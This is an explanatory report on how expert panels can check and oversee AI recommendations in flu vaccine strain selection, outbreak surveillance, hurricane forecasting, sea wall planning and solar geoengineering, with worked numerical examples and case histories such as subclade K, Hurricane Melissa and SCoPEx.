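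The advisers met in late September and reviewed flu activity from February to August, according to *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. On 25 September, WHO announced the same three strains it had recommended in February for the northern hemisphere. The southern flu season typically starts in April, so the advisers had to look about half a year ahead.

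Advisers for the Northern Hemisphere have to predict further ahead. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* puts their decision about nine months before the season. Companies need at least six months to make the vaccine, and vaccination campaigns begin in late summer or early autumn.

WHO's panel of advisers recommends the composition of influenza vaccines, and national regulators make the decision. Regulators and companies use the advice to develop, produce and license vaccines, according to WHO's *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2026). For the winter of 2026–27, WHO published its choice on 27 February, and the European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026) followed on 26 March. A regulator has that month to object before manufacturing has gone too far.

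### How an AI system ranks vaccines

VaxSeer, an AI system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes two predictions. One is how common each strain will be next season. The system estimates from a strain's protein sequence how fast it will spread, then uses equations to account for competition between strains. The other is how well each candidate vaccine matches each strain, measured by a common laboratory test of whether antibodies stop a virus from binding to red blood cells. As Gordon explains in *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection*, VaxSeer combines the two into a coverage score. In simplified form:

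coverage score = the sum, over all strains, of (predicted share of infections × predicted match)

In this invented example, an established strain and a new one may both circulate next winter, and the advisers can base the vaccine on either. A perfect match scores 0 and worse matches score below 0, so the best vaccine is the one that scores closest to 0.

| Vaccine based on | Match to established strain | Match to new strain | Score if the new strain causes 10% of infections | Score if it causes 50% |
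|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established strain | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| New strain | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.40 | −1.00 |

The better choice of vaccine changes when the new strain causes about 29% of infections. Near that point the two vaccines score almost the same, so debating the choice at length would waste meeting time.

The MIT team tested VaxSeer on ten past seasons, scoring its choices and WHO's using the strains that had circulated and laboratory results. For H3N2, one of the two main types of influenza A, VaxSeer's choice scored better than WHO's in nine seasons. For H1N1, the other type, it scored better or the same in six. If the two were equally good and seasons were independent, VaxSeer would win nine or more seasons out of ten about 1% of the time, and six or more about 38% of the time. The H3N2 result is therefore fairly strong evidence that VaxSeer scores better, but the H1N1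 result is weak evidence.

Nobody can measure whether VaxSeer's better-scoring choices would have led to fewer people getting ill, because no one received those vaccines. The researchers did find that predicted scores correlated strongly with the measured effectiveness of the vaccines people received. But VaxSeer models only one of the virus's surface proteins, and it leaves out dosage and people's earlier exposure to flu. It doesn't consider whether a factory can make the vaccine, which WHO's advisers have to do. Back-testing also lets developers adjust a system, even unintentionally, until it does well on seasons whose outcomes they know.

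Testing a system on seasons that haven't happened yet avoids that problem. *Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations* reports such a test for a rival system, beth-1. Its choices matched later viruses genetically at least as well as the current vaccine did, and the antibodies produced by vaccinated mice worked at least as well. However, mice are a poor substitute for people who have had flu many times.

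AI can also help advisers before they choose a vaccine. *A sequence-based proactive intelligence for influenza antigenic profiling improves vaccine strain selection* describes fluProfiler, which picks the viruses most worth testing in a laboratory. Its accuracy was similar to that of random selection, with about 25% fewer tests. This seems a safer first use of AI than choosing the vaccine, since a poor suggestion wastes only some laboratory time.

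### When the advisers and the AI disagree

In the invented example, the new strain makes up 2% of samples in late February. The advisers prefer the vaccine based on the established strain, while the AI recommends the one based on the new strain. They have a few days to decide.

Panel members should write down their own choice before seeing the AI's. If the choices differ, they should first find out which of the AI's two predictions is causing the disagreement, because different people can check each one. In this case, both sides accept the match scores but disagree about how fast the new strain will spread.

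When a new strain has a steady advantage over an established one, the ratio of new-strain to established-strain infections doubles at regular intervals. That ratio has about 44 weeks to grow before the winter peak.

| Ratio doubles every | New strain's share of infections at the winter peak | Better vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 98% | New strain |
| 8 weeks | 48% | New strain |
| 12 weeks | 21% | Established strain |

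The AI is right if the ratio doubles faster than about every ten weeks. The advisers can now check this doubling time in several countries. If the new strain is growing only where laboratories have recently begun to sequence more viruses, its apparent growth may only reflect the extra sequencing. The calculation also assumes that no third strain appears, which is a strong assumption over 44 weeks.

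If the match scores are in dispute instead, a laboratory should start testing the AI's preferred strain as soon as the disagreement appears, ideally weeks before the meeting. Someone also has to ask the manufacturers whether they can grow it. Many flu vaccines still come from viruses grown in eggs, and WHO often recommends one strain for eggs and another for newer methods.

The advisers can sometimes delay a decision. In February 2019 they postponed the choice of an H3N2 strain by a month because the viruses were changing quickly, and announced it on 21 March. The companies still got the other strains on schedule. If the experts and the AI still disagree after a delay, the experts' choice should stand until the AI has a record of correct predictions. The panel can start building that record at once by sealing the AI's choice before the season and scoring both choices afterward. If the AI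 were no better than the experts, it would have only about a 3% chance of beating them five times in a row.

### The winter of subclade K

A flu vaccine can be a poor match for the circulating virus without any obvious mistake by the advisers, as happened in the northern winter of 2025–26. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) set the strains for that winter in February, before subclade K, a heavily mutated form of H3N2, appeared.

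| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | WHO recommends strains for the northern winter of 2025–26 |
| Late in the southern season of 2025 | Scientists first detect subclade K |
| 26 September 2025 | WHO recommends strains for the southern season of 2026, too early to include it |
| October 2025 | Researchers report subclade K after companies have distributed the northern vaccine |
| 27 February 2026 | WHO recommends a new H3N2 strain for the next northern winter |

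An AI system that picks from known viruses could not have chosen subclade K in February 2025 either. By September the virus was already spreading, and a good growth forecast might have helped, but it is unclear whether any existing system would have made one.

The vaccine reduced the risk of needing medical care for a subclade K illness by 37%, according to interim Canadian figures in CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, though many scientists had feared it would be useless. The reduction was 40% for H3N2 viruses as a whole, not much lower than in earlier years.

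Part of the explanation is that laboratories usually check a new strain against antibodies from ferrets. These ferrets have typically been exposed to flu only once, through infection or vaccination, while people have been exposed many times. Researchers at the Francis Crick Institute in London tested blood from 243 people of different ages, and most already had antibodies that recognised subclade K. Vaccination increased those antibodies further, according to Gavi's *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?*. Ruth Harvey, who led the study, still thinks it was reasonable to expect trouble, given what scientists knew at the time.

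If an AI system had read the genetic and ferret evidence in November 2025 and advised a health ministry to cancel its vaccination campaign, every fact in the advice could have been correct. The mistake would have been to conclude that a poorly matched vaccine gives no protection. If a million older people had faced a 2% risk of needing medical care for subclade K, a vaccine that was 37% effective would have prevented about 7,400 such illnesses. A panel with an immunologist would probably have asked for human blood tests before accepting the advice, and kept the campaign going in the meantime.

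The same episode is a reason for caution about coverage scores, which also depend on laboratory tests of vaccine match. WHO's advisers already review some human blood tests. Harvey's group has automated the method, making it practical to test many more people before each meeting.

### Checking an outbreak alert

People can often check an AI system's outbreak warning the same day. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has built prototypes that read outbreak reports, pull out the main facts and write accounts of how a health threat is developing. The JRC's *The Digital Health Perspectives* (July 2026) describes them. The JRC's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026) called the research exploratory and said AI could bring scattered information together faster than manual review.

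The clearest accuracy figures come from an earlier paper in the same programme, *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran three language models on each report and kept the answer that most of them gave. They then checked the results against experts' hand labels for 171 reports. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the system's answers that were right with the share of the recorded facts it found, and a perfect score is 1.

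| Fact in the report | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.96 |
| Date of outbreak | 0.87 |
| Disease | 0.85 |
| Number of confirmed cases | 0.66 |

The system was weakest at finding case counts, the number that matters most for deciding how to respond. It found only about 59% of the counts that the experts had recorded. The researchers couldn't test its death counts because the experts hadn't labelled them. These models are old, and current ones would very likely do better, but a panel should still have someone read the case count in the original report.

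Reviewers also need to check dates carefully. WHO's report on a 2018 outbreak of Nipah virus in India was dated 31 May, but the outbreak date in the text was 19 May. If cases doubled every five days, confusing dates 12 days apart would make the case count wrong by a factor of about five. *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes AI accounts of disasters that didn't show when each figure was reported or how it had changed. Experts gave these accounts an average of 6.56 out of 10 for trust. They found the diagrams of cause and effect the least useful part, and potentially misleading unless a person had checked them.

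The JRC gives several reasons for keeping people in charge. Language models invent facts, nobody can fully see how they reach an answer, and they are slow to absorb new knowledge, a serious fault when the disease is new. Places with poor data may get worse warnings, and surveillance can intrude on privacy. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* proposes AI agents as round-the-clock digital epidemiologists, but it too requires human oversight. It warns of circular reporting, a form of the circular evidence described earlier.

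False alarms are the other burden. Suppose a system screens 10,000 news items a week, of which two describe real outbreaks. If it catches 95% of real outbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 102 alerts, of which on average fewer than two will be real. Checking them all at half an hour each takes 51 hours, a little more than one person's working week. This is manageable because most checks are simple. An analyst phones the hospital and asks whether the patients exist and whether a laboratory has tested them.

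A country needs people who can make those decisions. *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs*, a paper on low- and middle-income countries, notes that a system from the company BlueDot warned of Covid-19 nine days before WHO's official alerts, and that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, consistently overestimated it. In November 2026, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) and Italy's national health institute trained 40 experts to use Epi+, a multilingual system for detecting and assessing health threats. ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) says nine pilot countries will start using it in 2027.

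A verified alert confirms that an outbreak exists but gives officials very little guidance on what to do next. The measures that follow take much longer to check than the alert.

| Advice | Evidence that could settle it | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a cluster of cases | A call to the hospital and a laboratory test | Hours to a few days |
| Close the schools | Infections and deaths afterwards, compared with similar places | Weeks, and the comparison may stay uncertain |
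| Give patients an existing drug | A randomised trial | Months |
| Approve a new drug | Several trials, one after another | Usually years |

The panel can wait for the answer in the first row. For the other rows, it has to decide what people may do in the meantime, and a wrong guess can stay in effect for months.

### Waits that no panel can remove

Britain's RECOVERY trial is probably the best example of how fast a drug trial can go. Doctors enrolled the first Covid-19 patient on 19 March 2020, and 89 days later, on 16 June, the organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The trial moved this fast even with more than 175 hospitals taking part.

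In *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2021), the RECOVERY Collaborative Group reported that 22.9% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%. The size of a benefit largely determines how many patients a trial has to enrol. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference among ventilated patients, doctors would need two equal groups of about 240. For the smaller difference among all patients, they would need about 3,700 in each group. They would then have to follow the last patient for another four weeks.

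Skipping the RECOVERY trial would have been a mistake, because experts were leaning towards the wrong conclusions from the available evidence. In March 2020 WHO advised doctors not to give steroids routinely outside trials. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug with promising laboratory results. RECOVERY's organisers reported on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation ten days later. If an AI system had recommended steroids and rejected hydroxychloroquine in March, a careful panel might well have overruled it on both, when the right decision would have been to test each drug first.

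For the first Covid-19 vaccine authorised in the United States, human review took 21 of the 137 days from the start of the main trial to authorisation. Pfizer and BioNTech began the trial on 27 July 2020 and applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, with one abstention, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day.

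The FDA could perhaps have moved a week or two faster, which would have mattered with thousands of people dying each day. But it had asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose to catch side effects that appear late. Supply was also limited. Pfizer had started production before it knew whether the vaccine worked, but still expected to make at most 50 million doses for the whole world by the end of 2020, enough for 25 million people. A panel can recommend early production as soon as a trial begins. It risks money rather than patients' safety, and is one of the few ways to shorten the wait for doses.

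Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines can also shorten the wait. According to CIDRAP, mRNA flu vaccines might take six to eight weeks to make instead of six months. In February 2026 the FDA refused to consider one from Moderna, then reversed its decision a week later. With such a vaccine, the advisers in the invented example could choose in early July instead of late February. By then the new strain would have reached about 32%, 9% or 5% of infections, depending on whether the ratio doubled every 4, 8 or 12 weeks. Knowing the actual share would have resolved most of their disagreement with the AI.

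Trials remain slow even when AI finds the drug. The clearest current example is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with generative AI. Insilico gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, on 9 September 2026. According to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well. Lung scarring develops slowly, so trials of a drug for an acute infection could produce results sooner. Even so, a government that receives an AI-designed antiviral in the first week of a pandemic should plan to face the first wave without it.

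### Advice that contains dangerous information

Some advice on disease control could help someone trying to cause an outbreak. The main precedent for handling such advice is a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a virus that could spread between ferrets through the air. In December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

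Supporters of that advice feared an attack or a laboratory accident. Opponents replied that laboratories needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Both sides had a point. One compromise was to give the details only to people with a good reason to have them, but nobody had a working system for choosing those people or sending them the information. Partly for this reason, experts at a WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured eventual publication in full.

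The board looked at revised versions of the papers at the end of March. It supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full within three months. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce that result. The authors, editors and reviewers had already read the information the board was trying to control.

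A panel that reviews AI advice should have a biosecurity specialist screen any recommendation about dangerous germs before it reaches the members. If it contains hazardous details, the specialist stops it from circulating, and nobody pastes it into another AI system for a second opinion. Two or three cleared experts then examine the full text. The other members receive a version that states the proposed action, the expected benefit and how serious the danger is.

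Reviewers can often reach a decision without seeing the dangerous details of a recommendation. If an AI system recommends testing a bird-flu vaccine against mutations the virus might acquire, a vaccine scientist can judge whether the results would be useful, and a laboratory manager can judge whether the building is safe enough, without either seeing the list of mutations. Reviewers should also ask whether a harmless substitute for the live virus would answer the same question.

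Secrecy means fewer people can catch a mistake, and it can protect officials from embarrassment as easily as it protects the public from a virus. A second cleared expert, from outside the office that asked for the advice, should therefore confirm that the shortened version is fair and that the details are dangerous. The panel should also agree in advance which laboratories may receive the details and who keeps the record of access, because nobody had these arrangements ready in 2012.

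If time runs out, officials should by default withhold the hazardous details, because they can release information later but can't take it back. They should still go ahead with any protective measures that don't need those details.

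## Climate survival: from storm warnings to measures that cannot be tested first

Climate survival is people's ability to keep living safely in a place as its climate changes. Decisions that affect it range from tonight's evacuation order to a sea wall meant to last until 2100. An expert panel can learn from its mistakes only once it sees the outcomes, which takes far longer for some decisions than for others.

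| Decision | When an error shows | Outcomes to learn from in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a coast about a hurricane | Within days | More than 100 Atlantic storms |
| Opening cooling centres in heatwaves | After several summers | Ten summers |
| Building a sea wall or moving a town | After decades | Perhaps none |
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | After decades, and only at full scale | None |

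A heat plan is hard to judge from a single summer. Suppose a city normally has 100 heat deaths a summer and a new plan prevents 20 of them. Even if every summer were equally hot, chance alone would typically move the count by about 10, and because some summers are hotter than others, the real count varies far more. Like a monsoon forecast, a heat plan gets one result a year, so the city needs several summers of data, or a comparison with similar cities, to tell whether the plan works.

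### How hurricane forecasters tested an AI model

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has the best-documented record of experts routinely deciding how far to follow an AI system. Its forecasters are government staff, not a panel, but they judge AI output before the public acts on it. Every six hours they forecast the position of a storm's centre and the strength of its winds, up to five days ahead. After the season they compare each forecast with what the storm did.

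The AI company Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on decades of global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. In a retrospective test on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). A team at Colorado State University evaluated the model before the 2025 season and found it at least comparable to the best models in use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in June that Kate Musgrave, who led the team, wanted to confirm that result with real-time forecasts. The 2025 season therefore tested the model on forecasts made in advance.

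NHC forecasters first watched the model's output as an experiment, then began to use it as they gained experience. Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science officer, describes this in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). He warned against judging a new model by its performance in one storm.

Forecasters release each official forecast three hours after the observations it starts from, and some models take longer than that to run. When a model is late, they shift its previous run to match the storm's latest position and strength. Then they compare it with the other guidance, including physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere, and blends of several models. One blend gives more weight to models that have done well before, much as Roger Cooke's method does with experts. AI and physics-based models tend to make different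 kinds of error, so adding an AI model to the blend can help more than adding another physics-based one.

### Hurricane Melissa

When Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025, the winds steering it were weak and the models gave different forecasts. Some predicted that a weak storm would move towards Haiti, others that it would strengthen on its way to Jamaica. Five days before landfall, Melissa was still a tropical storm with 40-knot winds (a knot is 1.85 km/h). NHC predicted that it would reach western Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane, the second-strongest class, with winds of 125 knots. The next day's forecast track passed within 11 nautical miles of where Melissa came ashore, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Almost three days before landfall, NHC raised its forecast to Category 5, and on 28 October Melissa struck Jamaica with winds of 160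 knots.

DeepMind's model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026). The AI seems to have identified the right category about two days before the official forecast did. But over all the forecasts for Melissa, the official ones had smaller wind speed errors than any model, including DeepMind's, up to four days ahead, so the early result doesn't mean the forecasters should have copied the AI. The AI's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better.

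One storm also can't show whether 80% was the right level of confidence. That would take a long series of such forecasts. The model clearly made forecasters more willing to predict something extreme. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) credits AI models and better regional ones with giving forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive forecasts of storm strength. NHC had never before predicted that a Category 1 hurricane would reach Category 5.

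Hurricane Melissa killed 45 people and did $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica, and killed 95 people across the region, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). Cuba evacuated nearly 700,000 people. The World Meteorological Organization's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica and Caribbean islands* reported no deaths there, though Reinhart's later count includes one. Nobody can say how many people the early warnings saved. An accurate forecast of a storm's track doesn't protect people from rivers that flood far from its centre. Melissa never came ashore in Haiti, where Reinhart counted 43 deaths and flooding did most of the harm.

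### Two seasons of results

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored the official forecasts and the models on the same set of 2025 forecasts. The table gives average errors, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's model second. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km) and wind errors in knots.

| Days ahead | Atlantic track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific track | Eastern Pacific wind |
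|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic, and 22% smaller at five days in the eastern Pacific. Their wind speed forecasts were similarly accurate in the Atlantic, but the official forecasters did better in the Pacific at every range.

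The forecasters could see the model's earlier runs, so these are not the scores of people working without AI. When they departed from the model's predicted storm track, they often made the forecast worse. The five-day comparison uses 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones, but these came from at most about a dozen storms in each ocean, because the model was not available early in the season. Forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, so the samples are effectively smaller than those counts.

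There is also a conflict of interest. Two people who wrote the verification report also co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper on the model. Musgrave, Hogsett and James Franklin are co-authors of that paper too. Franklin is a retired NHC branch chief whose figures underlie most reporting on the 2026 season. NHC scores every model by the same fixed rules, which leaves little room for favouritism. But NHC staff also decide afterwards where each storm really was, so an outside team should occasionally repeat the scoring.

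The AI's track forecasts look even better in 2026. Up to 6 September, its five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30%, while the two were about level on wind speed, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (WPLG Local 10, 2026). In October, Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida. The main American and European physics-based models had forecast landfall farther west and at least a day later. Three days out, DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). NHC's forecast of the storm's strength was better, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

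All these figures are preliminary. The Atlantic had ten named storms during the year, and only Isaias became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Most of the new evidence comes from the eastern Pacific, which had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026).

### What forecasters add to a model that beats them

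Someone has to notice when a model forecasts one thing well and another badly. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model forecast hurricane tracks well, but its forecasts of hurricane strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. An official who had seen the track forecasts prove accurate might easily have trusted the wind speeds too. In August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that, in back-tests, cut the error in its strength forecasts to a third of what it had been. So far the correction applies only to the model's single forecast, not to the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer.

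Each new model needs the same scrutiny. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports small but consistent gains over DeepMind's previous model in predicting where storms go and how strong they get. But the new model's forecasts of a storm's strength and size were more tightly bunched than the previous model's, which made them overconfident. An emergency manager who plans for the worst case in the forecast range would prepare for too weak a storm.

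Forecasters also catch more of the most dangerous cases, in which a storm intensifies rapidly, meaning its winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Between 2023 and 2025, their official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models that NHC compared them with. Nobody fully understands why DeepMind's model predicts strength so well from such coarse data, so it is hard to foresee when the model will fail.

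The official forecast is also steadier than the model's. In September 2026 DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii, but its early forecasts jumped around while NHC's moved gradually east. Suppose a forecaster moves the official track only halfway towards each new model run. If the model jumps 80 miles east and then back six hours later, the official track moves 40 miles east and then 20 back. If the jump was right and the model stays there, the official track is still 10 miles short after three updates. A county that has to order buses for an evacuation may gladly accept that lag. NHC gives up some accuracy for steadiness, which may explain part of the model's lead in track accuracy.

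NHC's director, Michael Brennan, describes the work after a forecast as translating it into hazards, since people need to know whether water will reach their street. National weather services issue the official warnings and are responsible for them, including in the countries where DeepMind is testing its models with local forecasters.

These are good reasons to keep forecasters, but not to let them redraw every track. Asked whether AI will replace them, Hogsett gave a "resounding no", as one would expect from NHC's own science officer. A better test would be to start from the AI's track, record a reason for each large departure, and score the departures after the season. If the departures make the track worse and emergency managers don't benefit from the steadiness, forecasters should make fewer of them.

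### Why the record does not carry over to sea walls

Suppose engineers estimate that the sea will come over a new wall once in 1,000 years, but the true figure is once in 100. The chance of 30 years without a flood is then 74% (0.99^30). It would be 97% if the engineers were right (0.999^30), so 30 years without a flood would hardly help anyone tell whether the estimate was correct. A hurricane model is easier to check because it makes hundreds of testable forecasts in one season.

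Long-range advice also covers conditions that have never been recorded. DeepMind's model could learn from thousands of storms because next week's atmosphere resembles past ones. Nobody has measurements of a coast in 2100, or of a large ice sheet collapsing in a warming world. An AI system that has learned only from the past may fail in those conditions without any sign of trouble in its back-tests.

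Acting on the advice also changes the result. A sea wall makes a town look safe, so people build behind it. If the wall halves the chance of a flood while the number of homes behind it doubles, the average number of homes flooded each year stays the same. An evacuation, by contrast, doesn't change a hurricane's path, so forecasters can still check their prediction of it.

Some parts of a long-range recommendation are still easy to test. Surveyors can measure land elevation, and engineers can test a storm-surge model against past floods. A panel should check these parts properly and keep them separate from the assumptions about 2100.

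### A sea wall under four futures

In this invented example, a coastal town has 1,200 homes behind an earth bank. The sea has a 1% chance of coming over the bank in any year. An AI system recommends a $60 million wall, 0.6 metres higher than the bank, as the cheapest way to keep the yearly risk at or below 1% until 2100.

The panel asks how much sea-level rise the system assumed, and the answer is 0.6 metres, a middle figure. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC put the most likely global rise by 2100 at 0.44 metres above the 1995–2014 average with low emissions, 0.56 with intermediate emissions and 0.77 with very high emissions. It could not rule out nearly 2 metres, because scientists don't know how fast the ice sheets might break up. The panel rounds these figures to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2 metres and, for simplicity, counts them from today.

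A hydrologist on the panel studies the local tide gauge and finds that each 0.3 metres of rise makes a flood of a given height ten times as frequent. This gives

floods over the wall per year = 0.01 × 10^((rise − added height) ÷ 0.3)

where both heights are in metres.

| Rise by 2100 | Old bank | Wall 0.6 m higher | Wall 1.2 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Every 5 years | Every 460 years | Less than once in 10,000 years |
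| 0.6 m | Every year | Every 100 years | Every 10,000 years |
| 0.8 m | 5 times a year | Every 22 years | Every 2,200 years |
| 2 m | Every high tide | Most high tides | 5 times a year |

The AI's wall gives the protection promised in the recommendation if the sea rises by 0.6 metres or less. At 0.8 metres it fails the town's standard, and at 2 metres neither wall is enough. The formula is crude when floods become that frequent, but the town would be uninhabitable in any case.

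An engineer then points out an option the AI left out. The recommended wall has narrow foundations, so making it higher later would mean rebuilding it for $100 million. Wider foundations would add $15 million now, and raising the wall by another 0.6 metres would then cost $25 million. Moving everyone inland would cost $250,000 per home, or $300 million. The panel assumes that in the 2-metre future, a town that builds either wall first pays to raise it and later has to move anyway.

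| Rise by 2100 | AI's wall | Wall that can be raised | Move everyone now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | $60 million | $75 million | $300 million |
| 0.6 m | $60 million | $75 million | $300 million |
| 0.8 m | $160 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| 2 m | $460 million | $400 million | $300 million |

The wider foundations save $60 million if the rise exceeds 0.6 metres and waste $15 million if it doesn't, so they are worth buying if the chance of that rise is above 20% (15 ÷ 75). Moving everyone now is cheapest only in the 2-metre scenario, and would be worth the money on average only if that scenario had a chance of about two-thirds or more. The IPCC gives no probability for it, but few specialists would put it near two-thirds.

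These sums count a dollar spent in 2070 the same as a dollar spent today. If the AI used a discount rate of just under 3% a year, a dollar in 2070 would count for about 30 cents, and the break-even chance would rise from 20% to 67%. The AI's cheap wall could then come out ahead on cost without any error in the engineering. How much to care about people who will live there in 2070 is a value judgment, so the deciding body has to make it openly. The sums also leave out deaths, flood damage and what losing their town means to people.

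Waiting won't soon reveal which future is coming. In the IPCC's projections the sea rises by about 0.2 metres by 2050 whether emissions are low or very high. The town therefore needs a rule for acting on what it measures. Suppose that moving 1,200 households takes 25 years from the decision to the last removal van. The raised wall meets the 1% standard until the sea has risen 1.2 metres, so the move must begin when

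rise so far = 1.2 metres − 25 × yearly rise

If the sea is rising by 10 millimetres a year, the town can wait to start moving until the sea has risen 0.95 metres. At 30 millimetres a year, it has to start at 0.45 metres. The global average is now about 4 or 5 millimetres a year. A rule based only on the height of the sea would start the move too late if the sea rose quickly.

The panel accepts the recommendation with conditions: wider foundations, a published review of the tide gauge every five years, a named official who must act when the rule is met, and limits on new homes behind the wall. One member dissents, arguing that families who want to leave now should get help while the town can still afford it. The council could offer to buy their homes without requiring anyone else to leave.

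### Assessments that take years

The IPCC's sea-level figures went through one of the largest expert reviews ever. The 2021 report that contains them had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 sources and received 78,007 review comments. The other two main reports in that cycle received 62,418 and 59,212, bringing the total to almost 200,000. If each comment takes ten minutes to read and answer, the comments on the first report alone would take 13,000 hours, which is more than a year of work for the hypothetical panel of 12 with its 240 expert-hours a week.

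The authors first met in June 2018, and the report appeared in August 2021. That is far too slow for a hurricane but reasonable for a sea wall. However, the evidence ages. The report could cite only research accepted by the end of January 2021, and governments are still arguing about when the next reports will come out. The town's panel can start from the IPCC's ranges and spend its time on later studies of the ice sheets and on whether the local land is sinking. AI could find those studies, or group duplicate comments in a review as large as the IPCC's, but a named expert should still answer each objection.

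### Cooling the planet

Some scientists study whether aircraft or balloons could cool the Earth by spreading tiny particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, to reflect sunlight. If an AI system recommended doing this, a panel could not ask for a small trial first. Global temperature varies by roughly 0.1 °C from year to year even without any trend. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cooling of 0.1 °C, scientists would need to compare about 16 years before the trial began with 16 years after, and the trial would affect everyone on Earth throughout those later years. They would also have to separate the cooling from continued warming. Changes in regional rainfall could take longer to detect.

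Stopping is not safe either, though most staged rollouts depend on being able to stop without doing harm. If a large programme had hidden a lot of warming and ended suddenly, much of that warming would return within years.

Small outdoor experiments can answer narrower questions, such as how particles spread and react. The best-known proposal, Harvard University's SCoPEx, would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up. Harvard set up an advisory committee in July 2019. The committee could recommend stopping a flight, but the university and its researchers kept the final decision. The researchers planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything.

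That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to object. They complained that the committee had no Swedish member and consisted almost entirely of people from the United States. On 31 March the committee, which Harvard had announced 20 months earlier, recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, also pulled out. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without a flight.

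The balloon test posed almost no physical danger, so supporters could fairly call this a false rejection of useful research. Opponents were instead judging whether a harmless first step would make full-scale cooling more likely. The committee's advice worked because Harvard followed it. But the people with the most local knowledge were not on the committee and had to object by letter. Giving them a seat in 2019 might have brought out the objection before anyone had booked a launch site.

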